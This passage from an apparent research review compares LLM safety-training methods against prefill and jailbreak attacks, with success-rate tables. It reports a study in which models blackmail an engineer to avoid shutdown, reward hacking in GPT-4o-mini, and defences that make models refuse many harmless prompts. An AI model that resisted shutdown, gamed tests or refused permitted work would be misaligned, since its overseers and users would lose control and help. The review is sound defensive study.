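In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) aimed to overcome shallow alignment by training a model to have a safe character. They used a language model to invent a kind, honest and principled person, then to answer questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that person. To add variety, they rewrote these questions as everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours. The dataset also contains 240 jailbreak prompts with refusals in the character's voice, so the method still includes some refusal training.

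The comparison model was trained on the same 240 prompts, paired with ordinary refusals, plus enough general conversation to match the total length. Pang and colleagues then prefilled each reply with a short sentence introducing the requested answer. The table shows the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests. None of the six chat or base models produces a reasoning trace before answering.

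| Model | No added training | Ordinary refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B, base | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Safe-role training cut the success rate of prefill attacks by more than half on all four base models, without using any harmful replies. It made one of the two chat models worse and left the other about the same. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because a chat model already has a character, which the new one has to replace.

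An ablation casts some doubt on their explanation. It removed the everyday situations, which should teach the character best, yet prefills succeeded only about 4% of the time on Gemma and on the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. Refusals make up a larger share of the remaining data, and both models answered fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. Gemma fully answered 10% without the situations and 42% with them, while Qwen fully answered 20% and 36%. Some of the resistance to prefills therefore seems to come from refusing more often in general. Llama was an exception, since the everyday situations made it both more resistant and more helpful.

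Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for a different kind of misbehaviour. It examines what models do when a fictional scenario gives them a reason to act badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave older Claude models supervised training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The models' misconduct on one test of the fictional scenarios fell to about zero, even though the model faces no dilemma itself in the training data. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

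This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns a model's own misconduct rather than its response to harmful requests. Still, it shows that examples of good reasoning can carry over to situations that don't appear in them.

### Recovery at answer time

If a model can already reason safely, a well-placed reminder might prompt it to do so without retraining. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this on six reasoning models that take both images and text. Their method, SafeThink, uses Llama-Guard to score each reasoning step as the model writes it. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

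Averaged over five of the models, attack success fell from 44% to 5%, while accuracy on reasoning problems stayed at 63.5%. Allowing the reminder only in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The test was fairly strict, because an attack counted as successful if any of three responses had harmful content in its trace or answer. Accuracy on reasoning problems doesn't measure how often the models would refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

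The reminder's wording mattered. "Wait, think again," which doesn't mention safety, left the reasoning below the safety threshold. Resampling without a reminder also failed, since even the safest of 20 alternative next steps fell short, whereas two samples could be enough with the reminder. Under a jailbreak, these models therefore have almost no chance of recovering at the next step on their own, but a short safety reminder can make recovery likely.

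Any-Depth Alignment, by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, uses a cue with no safety content, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. About every 100 tokens, the software pauses the reply, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software returns it and stops. Otherwise, it deletes the branch and continues the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill, but inserting the marker raised this to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

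In a second version, a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity at the inserted marker to determine whether to stop the reply. The classifier stopped nearly all harmful replies after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, and attacks through the prompt, such as GCG and AutoDAN, succeeded less than 3% of the time. It worked about as well on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model. The marker alone was less effective on that model and often failed to trigger a refusal, even though the model's internal activity distinguished harmful text from harmless text.

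In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured signals for harmfulness and for refusal at each token of a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into related words. Both signals faded as the prefill got longer. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still above it.

J-Anchor measures both signals just before the reply begins, when the prefill can't yet have affected them. If they are strong enough to suggest a harmful request, it sets a target for the refusal signal,

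target = ρ × max(refusal at the start, harmfulness at the start)

and adds refusal activity at later tokens whenever the signal falls short. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 2 or 3, so the method pushes refusal well above its original level and does more than restore it.

On three chat models, 500-token prefills succeeded 83% to 94% of the time without a defence and at most 2.5% with J-Anchor. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, they still succeeded on 11.5% of StrongREJECT's requests with J-Anchor. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 5 percentage points on the first three models. One ablation weakens the explanation for Gemma 4, because pushing that model's activity in random directions also cut attack success, to 0.3%. On the other three models, most of the successful attacks still worked after random pushes.

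Yang and colleagues also found that Any-Depth Alignment makes models refuse far more harmless requests than its developers had reported. With the marker version, Llama 3.1 refused 41% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8% without it. With the classifier version, Gemma 4 refused 60%, up from 12%. These measurements come from a competitor, but they suggest that over-refusal needs checking on each new model.

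Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that as text got longer, harm became easier to detect at the inserted marker but harder to detect at the last ordinary token. The second result is consistent with Yong and Bach's work and J-Anchor's, in which signs of harm weaken as the text goes on. A model can apparently still assess the whole text when something prompts it to, even though that assessment influences the next word less and less.

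All three methods work only if someone runs them alongside the model. A company that hosts a model can do that, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

### How these methods do after a bad start

Supporters of recovery training can reply that most of these results come from models that start with no harmful steps in their reasoning, where making such steps rarer can be enough. Starting a model from reasoning that has already turned harmful is a harder test.

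The main tests of AltTrain by In and colleagues do not include a prefill. The closest test is a conversation that begins innocently and becomes harmful over several turns, so the model has its own earlier answers to build on. In that test, the model gave harmful answers 15% of the time with AltTrain, compared with 22.5% with STAR-1 and 52.5% with no safety training.

Lee and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a prefill either. In Fu and colleagues' tests, ThinkSafe resisted prefills less well than OPSA, which includes the model's own harmful attempts in training. But prefills succeeded against ThinkSafe only 8% of the time on the distilled Llama model.

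Yong and Bach tested prefills on StrongREJECT. Training on their 50 clean examples cut the prefills' success rate from 92% to 15% on s1.1 and from 94% to 14% on the Llama model. This is a large improvement for so little data, and it shows that clean traces can raise the recovery rate as well as lower the slip rate. But the trained s1.1 was still three times as likely to give a harmful answer to a prefilled request as to a plain one. RECAP's 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to only about 1% of prefilled requests. The two studies used different prefills and judges, so the size of the gap between these models is uncertain.

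SafeThink addresses reasoning that becomes harmful without a prefill, which is closer to ordinary use. But it relies on a guard to flag unsafe steps and discards them, so the model rarely has to detect the problem itself or continue from openly harmful text. Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor were tested on the longest prefills and had some of the lowest failure rates of any method here. However, those tests mostly used chat models, and Yang and colleagues turned off reasoning mode in both Qwen models. The classifier that worked on the distilled DeepSeek model ends the reply, so its results don't show whether the model would have recovered through its own reasoning.

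There is strong evidence that models recognise plainly harmful requests, and training without harmful steps can make them act on that recognition most of the time, even when their reasoning starts badly. The evidence is weaker on whether this training can match recovery training in those cases. Comparing AltTrain's 3,000-example version with RECAP on the same model, using prefills that neither had trained on, would test this much more directly.

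## Whether the written correction changes the decision

Recovery training teaches a model to write something like "this would be harmful, so I should stop" and then refuse. That sentence may not cause the refusal. The model may already have been about to refuse, or training may have changed how it answers regardless of what the trace contains. In either case, frequent corrections in a trace would be weak evidence that the model recovers well.

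### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured how much the trace contributes to the decision in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and Fortress and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

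Their first test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. They trained the probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the last layer's activity at the first token of the trace, and scored it on prompts left out of its training. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95, and it classified 76% to 88% of answers correctly when refusals and compliant answers were weighted equally. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

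Being able to predict a model's decision early in its reasoning doesn't prove that the model has already decided. Some prompts are easy, and a model that always refuses them will be predictable however carefully it reasons. Ri and colleagues make this point, so they also tested what happens later in the trace.

### What the rest of the trace changes

For each prompt, the team sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the variation at that cut is

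4q(1 − q)

averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875. The measured values were below 0.2 even at the 20% cut, which is roughly what a model would score if it gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time.

This measure shows whether the answers from one cut agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the answers from a later cut. If the team also made the models answer immediately after the cut here, as it did in a related test, a model could refuse every time at 20% and comply every time at 100%, and the variation would be zero at both.

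Another of their results suggests that such reversals are uncommon. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority answer stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Thinking made GPT-OSS refuse more prompts of both kinds, and it mostly made the other three models comply with more of both. Forcing the models to think past their usual stopping point changed little, whereas it had made the distilled models safer in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

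### Testing single sentences

In the test closest to the question of recovery, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once from one leaning to the other.

For each switch, the team cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome "locked" if at least 95% of the answers from the earlier cut were of the same kind. They called the switch "meaningful" if the share of refusals changed by a statistically significant amount between the two cuts, and "performative" if it didn't.

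About 74% of switches came when the outcome was already locked, but a locked outcome can still change. If all 100 answers comply before a correction and all 100 refuse after it, the switch counts as both locked and meaningful, and this is the kind of change recovery training is meant to produce. The share of performative switches is more informative, and it was also high, at 71% to 92%.

The true share of performative sentences may be somewhat lower, because all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences and a mislabelled sentence would usually look performative. With 100 answers on each side, the test could also miss a ten-point shift when the answers are evenly split. Even so, most of the visible hesitation in these traces seems to have had little effect on the answer. When a switch did have an effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text implied 87% to 98% of the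 time, so a written correction can sometimes change the decision.

### The same tests on trained defences

Ri and colleagues then tested three methods that insert safety text into the trace and six that retrain the model. SafePath opens the trace with "Let's think about safety first". SafeKey extends STAR-1 with training objectives that emphasise the sentence where a trace turns towards safety. R1-ACT, like AltTrain, inserts a judgment of whether the request is harmful. STAIR trains on preference pairs built from the model's own attempts, and RAPO uses GRPO to reward safety reasoning suited to the prompt's level of risk. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones.

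| Defence | Qwen3-8B, complied | Qwen3-8B, over-refused | GPT-OSS-20B, complied | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |
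| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

No defence improved both figures on any of the four models. ThinkSafe's over-refusal is the most surprising result, because Lee and colleagues measured it at 1.2% for the same Qwen model on XSTest. The harmless prompts here are much harder, so low over-refusal on XSTest may not predict much about over-refusal on requests that look more suspicious.

The inserted safety text changed decisions. On Olmo, SafePath's opening sentence cut compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 31% but raised over-refusal from 21% to 49%. The inserted text mostly reduced the number of switches in the traces, including the meaningful ones. It seems to have pushed the models towards refusal from the start, without making their reasoning about the request more careful.

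After retraining with ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own text, the first token still predicted the answer well, and switches became rarer whether or not they affected the answer. After retraining with STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use another model's traces, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11. There were also fewer switches overall, but about as many affected the answer as before, so these made up a larger share of the total. This modestly supports training on written reasoning.

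None of these defences trains the model to recover from harmful reasoning. STAIR and RAPO expose the model to its own worse attempts, but none of the tested models was trained to continue from counter-aligned prefills or from stored openings of its own unsafe traces. The tests did not include AdvChain, RECAP or Self-ReSET, so the finding that later reasoning seldom changes the decision has not yet been shown to hold for models trained to recover.

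### What this means for recovery training

The results for ordinary models partly support the case for recovery training. If the early part of a trace largely determines the answer and the later part seldom reverses it, a bad opening is dangerous. Peng and colleagues demonstrated this danger by using 200 words of borrowed reasoning to sharply lower the distilled models' safety. Their result also limits what we can conclude from the probe, because changing the opening changed the answer to the same prompt.

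Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in ordinary models have no measurable effect. This weakens one argument for RECAP, that its models question their own reasoning more often than DAPO's do. Self-ReSET's recovery rate doesn't show whether written corrections change the decision either, because it counts any safe answer after a flagged trace, with or without a correction in between.

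RECAP's models also stayed almost as safe when harmful text replaced the whole trace, so that they could not write a correction. Most of RECAP's robustness on StrongREJECT's plain requests must therefore come from something other than the written correction. Corrections could matter more for disguised requests, where the model may need the trace to work out what the user is asking for.

Running Ri and colleagues' sentence test on a RECAP model and a DAPO model with the same harmful prefills would show whether the written correction changes the decision. It does if refusals jump from near zero to near 100% at the correction, but not if nearly all the answers sampled just before it are already refusals.

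### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Zhou and colleagues studied the same gap by checking whether the trace and the answer are equally safe. They call a trace safe if it recognises the harm and acts on that recognition, or if a guard model classifies the whole trace as safe. The guard model classifies the answer separately. The mismatch rate is the share of responses in which either the trace or the answer is safe and the other is unsafe.

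The term "deceptive safety alignment" is stronger than the measure supports. The measure records whether the safety labels for the reasoning trace and the answer differ, but doesn't test for any intention to mislead. A low rate isn't always good, since a model whose traces and answers are all harmful would score zero.

On StrongREJECT's plain requests, the mismatch rate ranged from 0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 26% for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and with a harmful prefill it ranged from 2% to 37%. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell slightly with the prefill, although Zhou and colleagues say that prefills increased the mismatch for every model. Fewer of its traces recognised the harm after a prefill, and many of its answers were also unsafe, so trace and answer still agreed.

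A reward based only on the answer permits mismatches because harmful planning that ends in a refusal becomes more probable along with the refusal.

To look for the cause, Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts at two points, just before the trace begins and just after a marker that opens the final answer. In all three models they examined, activity for the two kinds of prompt differed much more at the answer marker. They suggest that rewarding only the answer concentrates a model's safety judgment there.

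Two facts count against that explanation. DeepSeek's distilled models learned by imitating R1's output, so no answer-only reward acted on them directly, and GPT-OSS-20B had the widest separation at the answer marker but no mismatches on plain requests. The measurement may matter more because it rules out the written trace as the source of the separation, since the team inserted the answer marker without letting the model reason first. This fits RECAP's replaced-trace result and the success of Any-Depth Alignment, which re-inserts a similar marker to prompt a refusal.

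The weak separation at the start of the trace does not contradict the first-token probe result. Zhou and colleagues measured the overall distance between prompts, while Ri and colleagues trained a classifier to find whatever small differences predict the answer.

### Rewarding the trace as well

For harmful prompts, SARA, Zhou and colleagues' training method, uses the reward

R = ½ · R(trace) · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R(answer)

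R(trace) and R(answer) are safety scores from 0 to 1. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number that come before the first sentence in which the model recognises the harm and acts on it. If there is no such sentence, k equals N and the trace adds nothing to the reward. Suppose the trace scores 0.9 and the answer scores 0.96. If the model recognises the harm and acts on it after two of ten sentences, the reward is 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84. If it never does, the reward is 0.48.

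The team trained two distilled models with and without the trace reward, and with and without harmful or over-cautious prefills on half the prompts. Their version of RECAP uses the answer-only reward with prefills. In the table, "recognised" is the share of traces with at least one sentence that recognises the harm and acts on it.

| Model and training | Prefilled: recognised | Prefilled: safe answers | Prefilled: mismatch | No prefill: recognised | No prefill: safe answers |
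|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 56.6% | 79.8% |
| 8B, answer reward | 51.8% | 99.8% | 35.5% | 75.2% | 99.2% |
| 8B, answer reward and prefills | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| 8B, both rewards | 62.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% | 89.0% | 97.8% |
| 8B, both rewards and prefills | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% | 72.8% | 95.4% |
| 14B, none | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% | 33.8% | 64.0% |
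| 14B, answer reward | 53.7% | 92.7% | 34.5% | 81.6% | 96.6% |
| 14B, answer reward and prefills | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% | 75.8% | 96.6% |
| 14B, both rewards | 76.4% | 90.2% | 18.8% | 90.2% | 95.2% |
| 14B, both rewards and prefills | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

The trace and the answer diverge most clearly in the second row, where answer-only training made almost every answer to a prefilled request safe, but the model recognised the harm in its trace no more often than before. Adding the trace reward improved the traces but made the answers slightly less safe. When training included prefills, unsafe answers to StrongREJECT's 313 prefilled requests rose from about 2 to 8 for the smaller model and from 3 to 13 for the larger one.

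When training rewarded only early recognition and not the answer, 71% of the smaller model's traces recognised the harm in prompts without a prefill, the same share as with RECAP, but only 87% of its answers were safe, compared with 99% with RECAP. Models can evidently learn to write the recognition without gaining the full benefit in their answers. The trace reward also did little against H-CoT, where SARA's share of safe answers was 2 points above RECAP's on the smaller model and equal to it on the larger.

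With the answer-only reward, the supplied prefills raised the larger model's rate of safe answers to prefilled requests by 6 points but did not raise the smaller model's, which was already near 100%. On prompts without a prefill, they made recognition less common in all four comparisons and never made the answers safer. These results are less favourable to RECAP than Peng and colleagues' own, but the two tests differ a lot. Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, made 4 attempts per prompt instead of 16, and used much shorter prefills. Their test prompts without prefills also came from the same source as the training prompts, and scores were too high to leave much room for improvement.

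The judge that detects recognition also supplied part of SARA's reward, so the model might have learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly. With two other judges, SARA's advantage over RECAP on the smaller model's prefilled traces was 15 and 18 points, close to the 17 measured with the original judge. The original judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93 of 100 responses.

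#### The opposite reward

Training can also reward a trace for being harmful. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) first observed that four current reasoning models seldom reasoned harmfully about 1,000 jailbreak prompts, but when they did, their answers tended to be harmful as well. Kim and Kumar argue that a model should be able to explore a harmful reading of a request and still answer safely, much as it explores wrong approaches in mathematics.

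The SEAR method rewards the trace for harmfulness, capped at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and separately rewards the answer for safety. For each attempt, it calculates separate advantages for the trace's tokens and the answer's tokens. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model writes a step-by-step plan for blackmail, then an instruction to stop, and then a refusal.

After a harmful prefill, SEAR's answers averaged 0.90 for safety on a set of plainly harmful requests and 0.82 on Fortress, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for training on the answer reward alone. SEAR also scored higher on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts (0.93 compared with 0.89). The gains are small, and most of the improvement on prefills also appeared when the trace and answer shared a single reward.

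SEAR and SARA reward opposite kinds of reasoning, yet both produce mostly safe answers. This is hard to explain if a safe answer depends on safe reasoning before it. SEAR's model may have learned to routinely follow harmful planning with a refusal. Kim and Kumar say that training the same model on harmless prompts discourages this, but they don't test it by sampling answers from just before and just after the written correction.

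### How training changes refusal inside the model

Training on written reasons could change how a model arrives at a refusal, even if a given correction doesn't change the answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three kinds of training on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, the same fine-tuning with added reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

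To find how each model represents refusal, the researchers subtracted its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction" for each layer. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasons.

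| Model | Jailbreak success: plain | With reasons | ORPO | XSTest over-refusal: plain | With reasons | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Written reasons barely improved resistance to WildJailbreak's prompts, but they cut over-refusal by 17 to 38 points. They seem to have made the models better at deciding when to refuse, which was also the main advantage of AdvChain over STAR-1. ORPO gave the strongest resistance to jailbreaks, but the training method may not explain its whole lead. ORPO needs paired answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different mix of prompts for it.

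Nguyen and colleagues also pushed each model's activity along its refusal direction. In Gemma, pushing at the layers where the signal was strong lowered jailbreak success by 19 points in the version trained with reasons and by 8 points in the version given plain fine-tuning. They suggest that the written reasoning may amplify the push, which would mean that the text influences the decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports a related pattern in the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, whose traces emphasised ethical reasons in normal use but left them out when the researchers steered its activity. The researchers didn't test whether deleting those reasons would make the model comply.

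Nguyen and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning or train any model to correct harmful reasoning. Their results show that reasons in the training data can change how a model computes a refusal, but not whether practice at correcting mistakes changes it further.

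## Whether rehearsing harmful reasoning teaches it

A model can't practise correcting harmful reasoning unless its training includes some. The main argument against including it is that training may strengthen the harmful reasoning along with the correction. Suppose a model considers helping with a fraud, rejects the idea and refuses. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both make the whole sequence more likely, including the part where it considers helping. The model may then correct harmful reasoning more reliably but also produce it more often, and the extra harmful reasoning does harm whenever the model fails to correct it.

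Two experiments outside recovery training suggest the worry that rehearsing harmful reasoning teaches it is reasonable. One put bad reasoning before good answers, and the other trained models on harmful answers before making them safe.

### Honest programs after dishonest reasoning

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Writing under their forum usernames, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) describe in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* how they made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini hack more often by training it only on honest work. They gave it programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by making a special exception for it, and the team counted any such exception as a hack. The training data came from three steps:

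1. Add an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it has to make special exceptions. Under this instruction, GPT-4o-mini hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten answers to each problem and keep one honest answer, if there is one. A language model judged which answers were hacks, and the team removed two or three that it had missed.
3. Delete the instruction and fine-tune the model on the 146 remaining examples.

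On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the team left the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Their explanation is that the reasoning in the examples focuses unusually heavily on passing the tests, and that the model learns to reason this way unprompted when the examples omit the instruction that led to this focus.

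A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. This mostly happens between models that share a base, so the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot before the training. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

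The mixed results make sense if training on honest answers reduces hacking while training on the reasoning before them increases it. A model that already hacks often will learn a lot from the answers but little new from the reasoning. The same could be true of safety training. The distilled DeepSeek models start out very unsafe, so attack success could fall a lot after recovery training even if the harmful steps did some damage. Checking for that damage requires a comparison with the same training without the harmful steps.

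The team also reports that training on honest answers with the instruction deleted produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction and may have taught the model to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the instruction deleted had the strongest effect.

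#### How suspicious the reasoning was

How surprising this result is depends on what the traces contain. In one trace, the model notices that a test wrongly gives 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considers a workaround, then decides to write the correct program first. A reader commented that the result would be only slightly surprising if all the traces looked like the published examples.

In reply, ariana_azarbal drew ten traces at random and judged two equally suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. A language model then checked the whole dataset. Half the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the test cases was wrong. The reader thought this was a large share, and suggested that the filter had favoured problems that are hard to hack, where talking about hacking is the closest a model can get to doing it. If so,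 keeping only one answer per problem should at least halve the effect on other models. The team had already kept only one answer per problem, which counts against this explanation.

The reader and ariana_azarbal both expected explicit talk about tests to cause much of the effect. The reader gave an 80% chance that removing every trace that stated an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on other models. If mentions of tests fell by half, ariana_azarbal expected the effect to shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Nobody in the discussion reported testing either forecast.

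AdvChain's data is made in a similar way. A teacher model writes the temptations in response to an instruction, which is left out when the trained model learns from them. ThinkSafe also deletes its instruction before training, but its instruction is to refuse, so the model becomes safer.

The important difference is that AdvChain follows each temptation with a statement of the danger and an argument against it, while the programming traces often just return to honest work. Another reader asked whether considering a hack and explicitly rejecting it would raise or lower hacking later. This is close to the central question about recovery training, but the post doesn't answer it. The post also covers only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and ariana_azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why current frontier models hack.

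### Models that have complied before

Yang, Yan and colleagues (*DANGERLENS*, 2026) asked whether harmful training leaves traces after safety training has hidden it. They used three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older family of chat models, and 1,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. They trained one copy of each model on only the safe answers, and another on the harmful answers first and then the safe ones. Both copies refused nearly every HarmBench request after training.

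The team then trained both copies on harmful answers and measured how quickly their safety broke down. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, averaged over three runs.

| Later harmful examples | 0.5B, never exposed | 0.5B, exposed | 4B, never exposed | 4B, exposed | 7B, never exposed | 7B, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
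| 400 | 27.0% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

Harmful fine-tuning increased harmful answers faster in the exposed models than in the never-exposed ones. The gap was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was 12 points after 200 examples but gone by 800. In the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was 4 points, less than the variation between runs. Exposure also mattered less here than the harmful fine-tuning itself, which raised the rate of harmful answers from almost zero to between 19% and 43% in 200 examples, even in the never-exposed models.

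The researchers also checked whether the exposed models differed internally from the others before the later training began. They used the Jacobian lens, as J-Anchor's developers did, to read the 20 highest-ranked words at several points in each answer. A language model then counted how many of those words named a harmful goal or a means to one. For example, the lens showed "phishing" in an exposed model while it refused a request, and the word appeared in that model's answer to the same request after training on 200 harmful examples. The exposed models had higher average counts at all three sizes, but the largest average gap was about 0.1 words out of 20. The difference seems to be real but small, and it doesn't show that the words cause the later breakdown.

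This exposure was much harsher than anything in recovery training, because the models learned to write complete harmful answers with no correction. They also had little chance to unlearn those answers. The harmful phase used batches of 4 examples and the safe phase batches of 64, at the same learning rate, so the models made 250 updates towards compliance and only about 16 towards refusal. The later harmful examples appear to come from the same 1,000 as the earlier ones, so the exposed models may have been relearning answers they had already seen. The exposed models also had more training in total, which might explain part of the gap regardless of what that training contained.

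DANGERLENS therefore supports only the claim that two models can refuse equally well without being equally safe to train further. Most recovery methods use harmful text that the model reads but doesn't learn to write, and DANGERLENS provides little evidence about the effects of such text.

### Which words each method trains on

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account. The table shows what each recovery method would do with four sentences from a reasoning trace responding to that request. "Context" means that the model reads the words but the update doesn't directly make them more probable.

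| Part of the trace | AdvChain | Reset token | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want a neighbour's password. | Trained | Context | Context | Context |
| Perhaps they share the account, so I could suggest some guesses. | Trained | Context | Context | Context |
| Nothing suggests that, and guessing would be breaking in. | Trained | The reset token takes its place and is trained | The model's own words, trained up or down by reward | The model's own words, trained up or down by reward |
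| I can't help with this. | Trained | Trained | The model's own words, trained up or down by reward | The model's own words, trained up or down by reward |

The column for the reset token describes its supervised stage, with the first two sentences standing for the start of a chat reply.

AdvChain's objective breaks down into one term for each sentence:

log p(trace) = log p(opening) + log p(temptation | opening) + log p(correction | opening, temptation) + log p(refusal | everything before)

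Increasing the temptation term makes slips more likely, and increasing the correction term makes recovery more likely. Supervised fine-tuning raises the model's score for each target token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the temptation has a 2% chance of starting and the correction a 30% chance, and each starts with a single token, the increases are proportional to 0.98 and 0.70. The less likely a model is to write the temptation, the more training raises the temptation's score. This is why the objection applies most strongly to AdvChain.

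Zhu and colleagues can answer that their samples always pair the temptation with a correction. A model that imitated these samples perfectly would start to justify helping with every harmful request, but it would correct itself each time and answer safely. The risk is that the two parts generalise differently. An unfamiliar jailbreak might trigger the temptation without the correction, especially if the model justifies helping in a way that the teacher never rebutted.

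An easy way to avoid teaching harmful reasoning is to leave the harmful words out of the loss, which Sel, Keshava and colleagues describe as typical of reset methods. The best evidence that this matters in reasoning models comes from Mao and colleagues. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak nearly tripled when they trained on the unsafe reasoning as well as the correction. Their traces contained a full line of harmful reasoning with a check at the end, so the effect might be smaller with AdvChain's shorter temptations. AdvChain's design doesn't require the model to learn the temptations, so training a version that masks them would be a simple way to test this.

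#### What reinforcement learning does with a slip

RECAP and Self-ReSET exclude the supplied opening from the update, but if the model adds harmful planning before it refuses, the reward for refusing still reinforces that planning. Both methods also train on attempts that start from an ordinary prompt. The model writes all of the reasoning in these attempts, so the update includes any harmful part.

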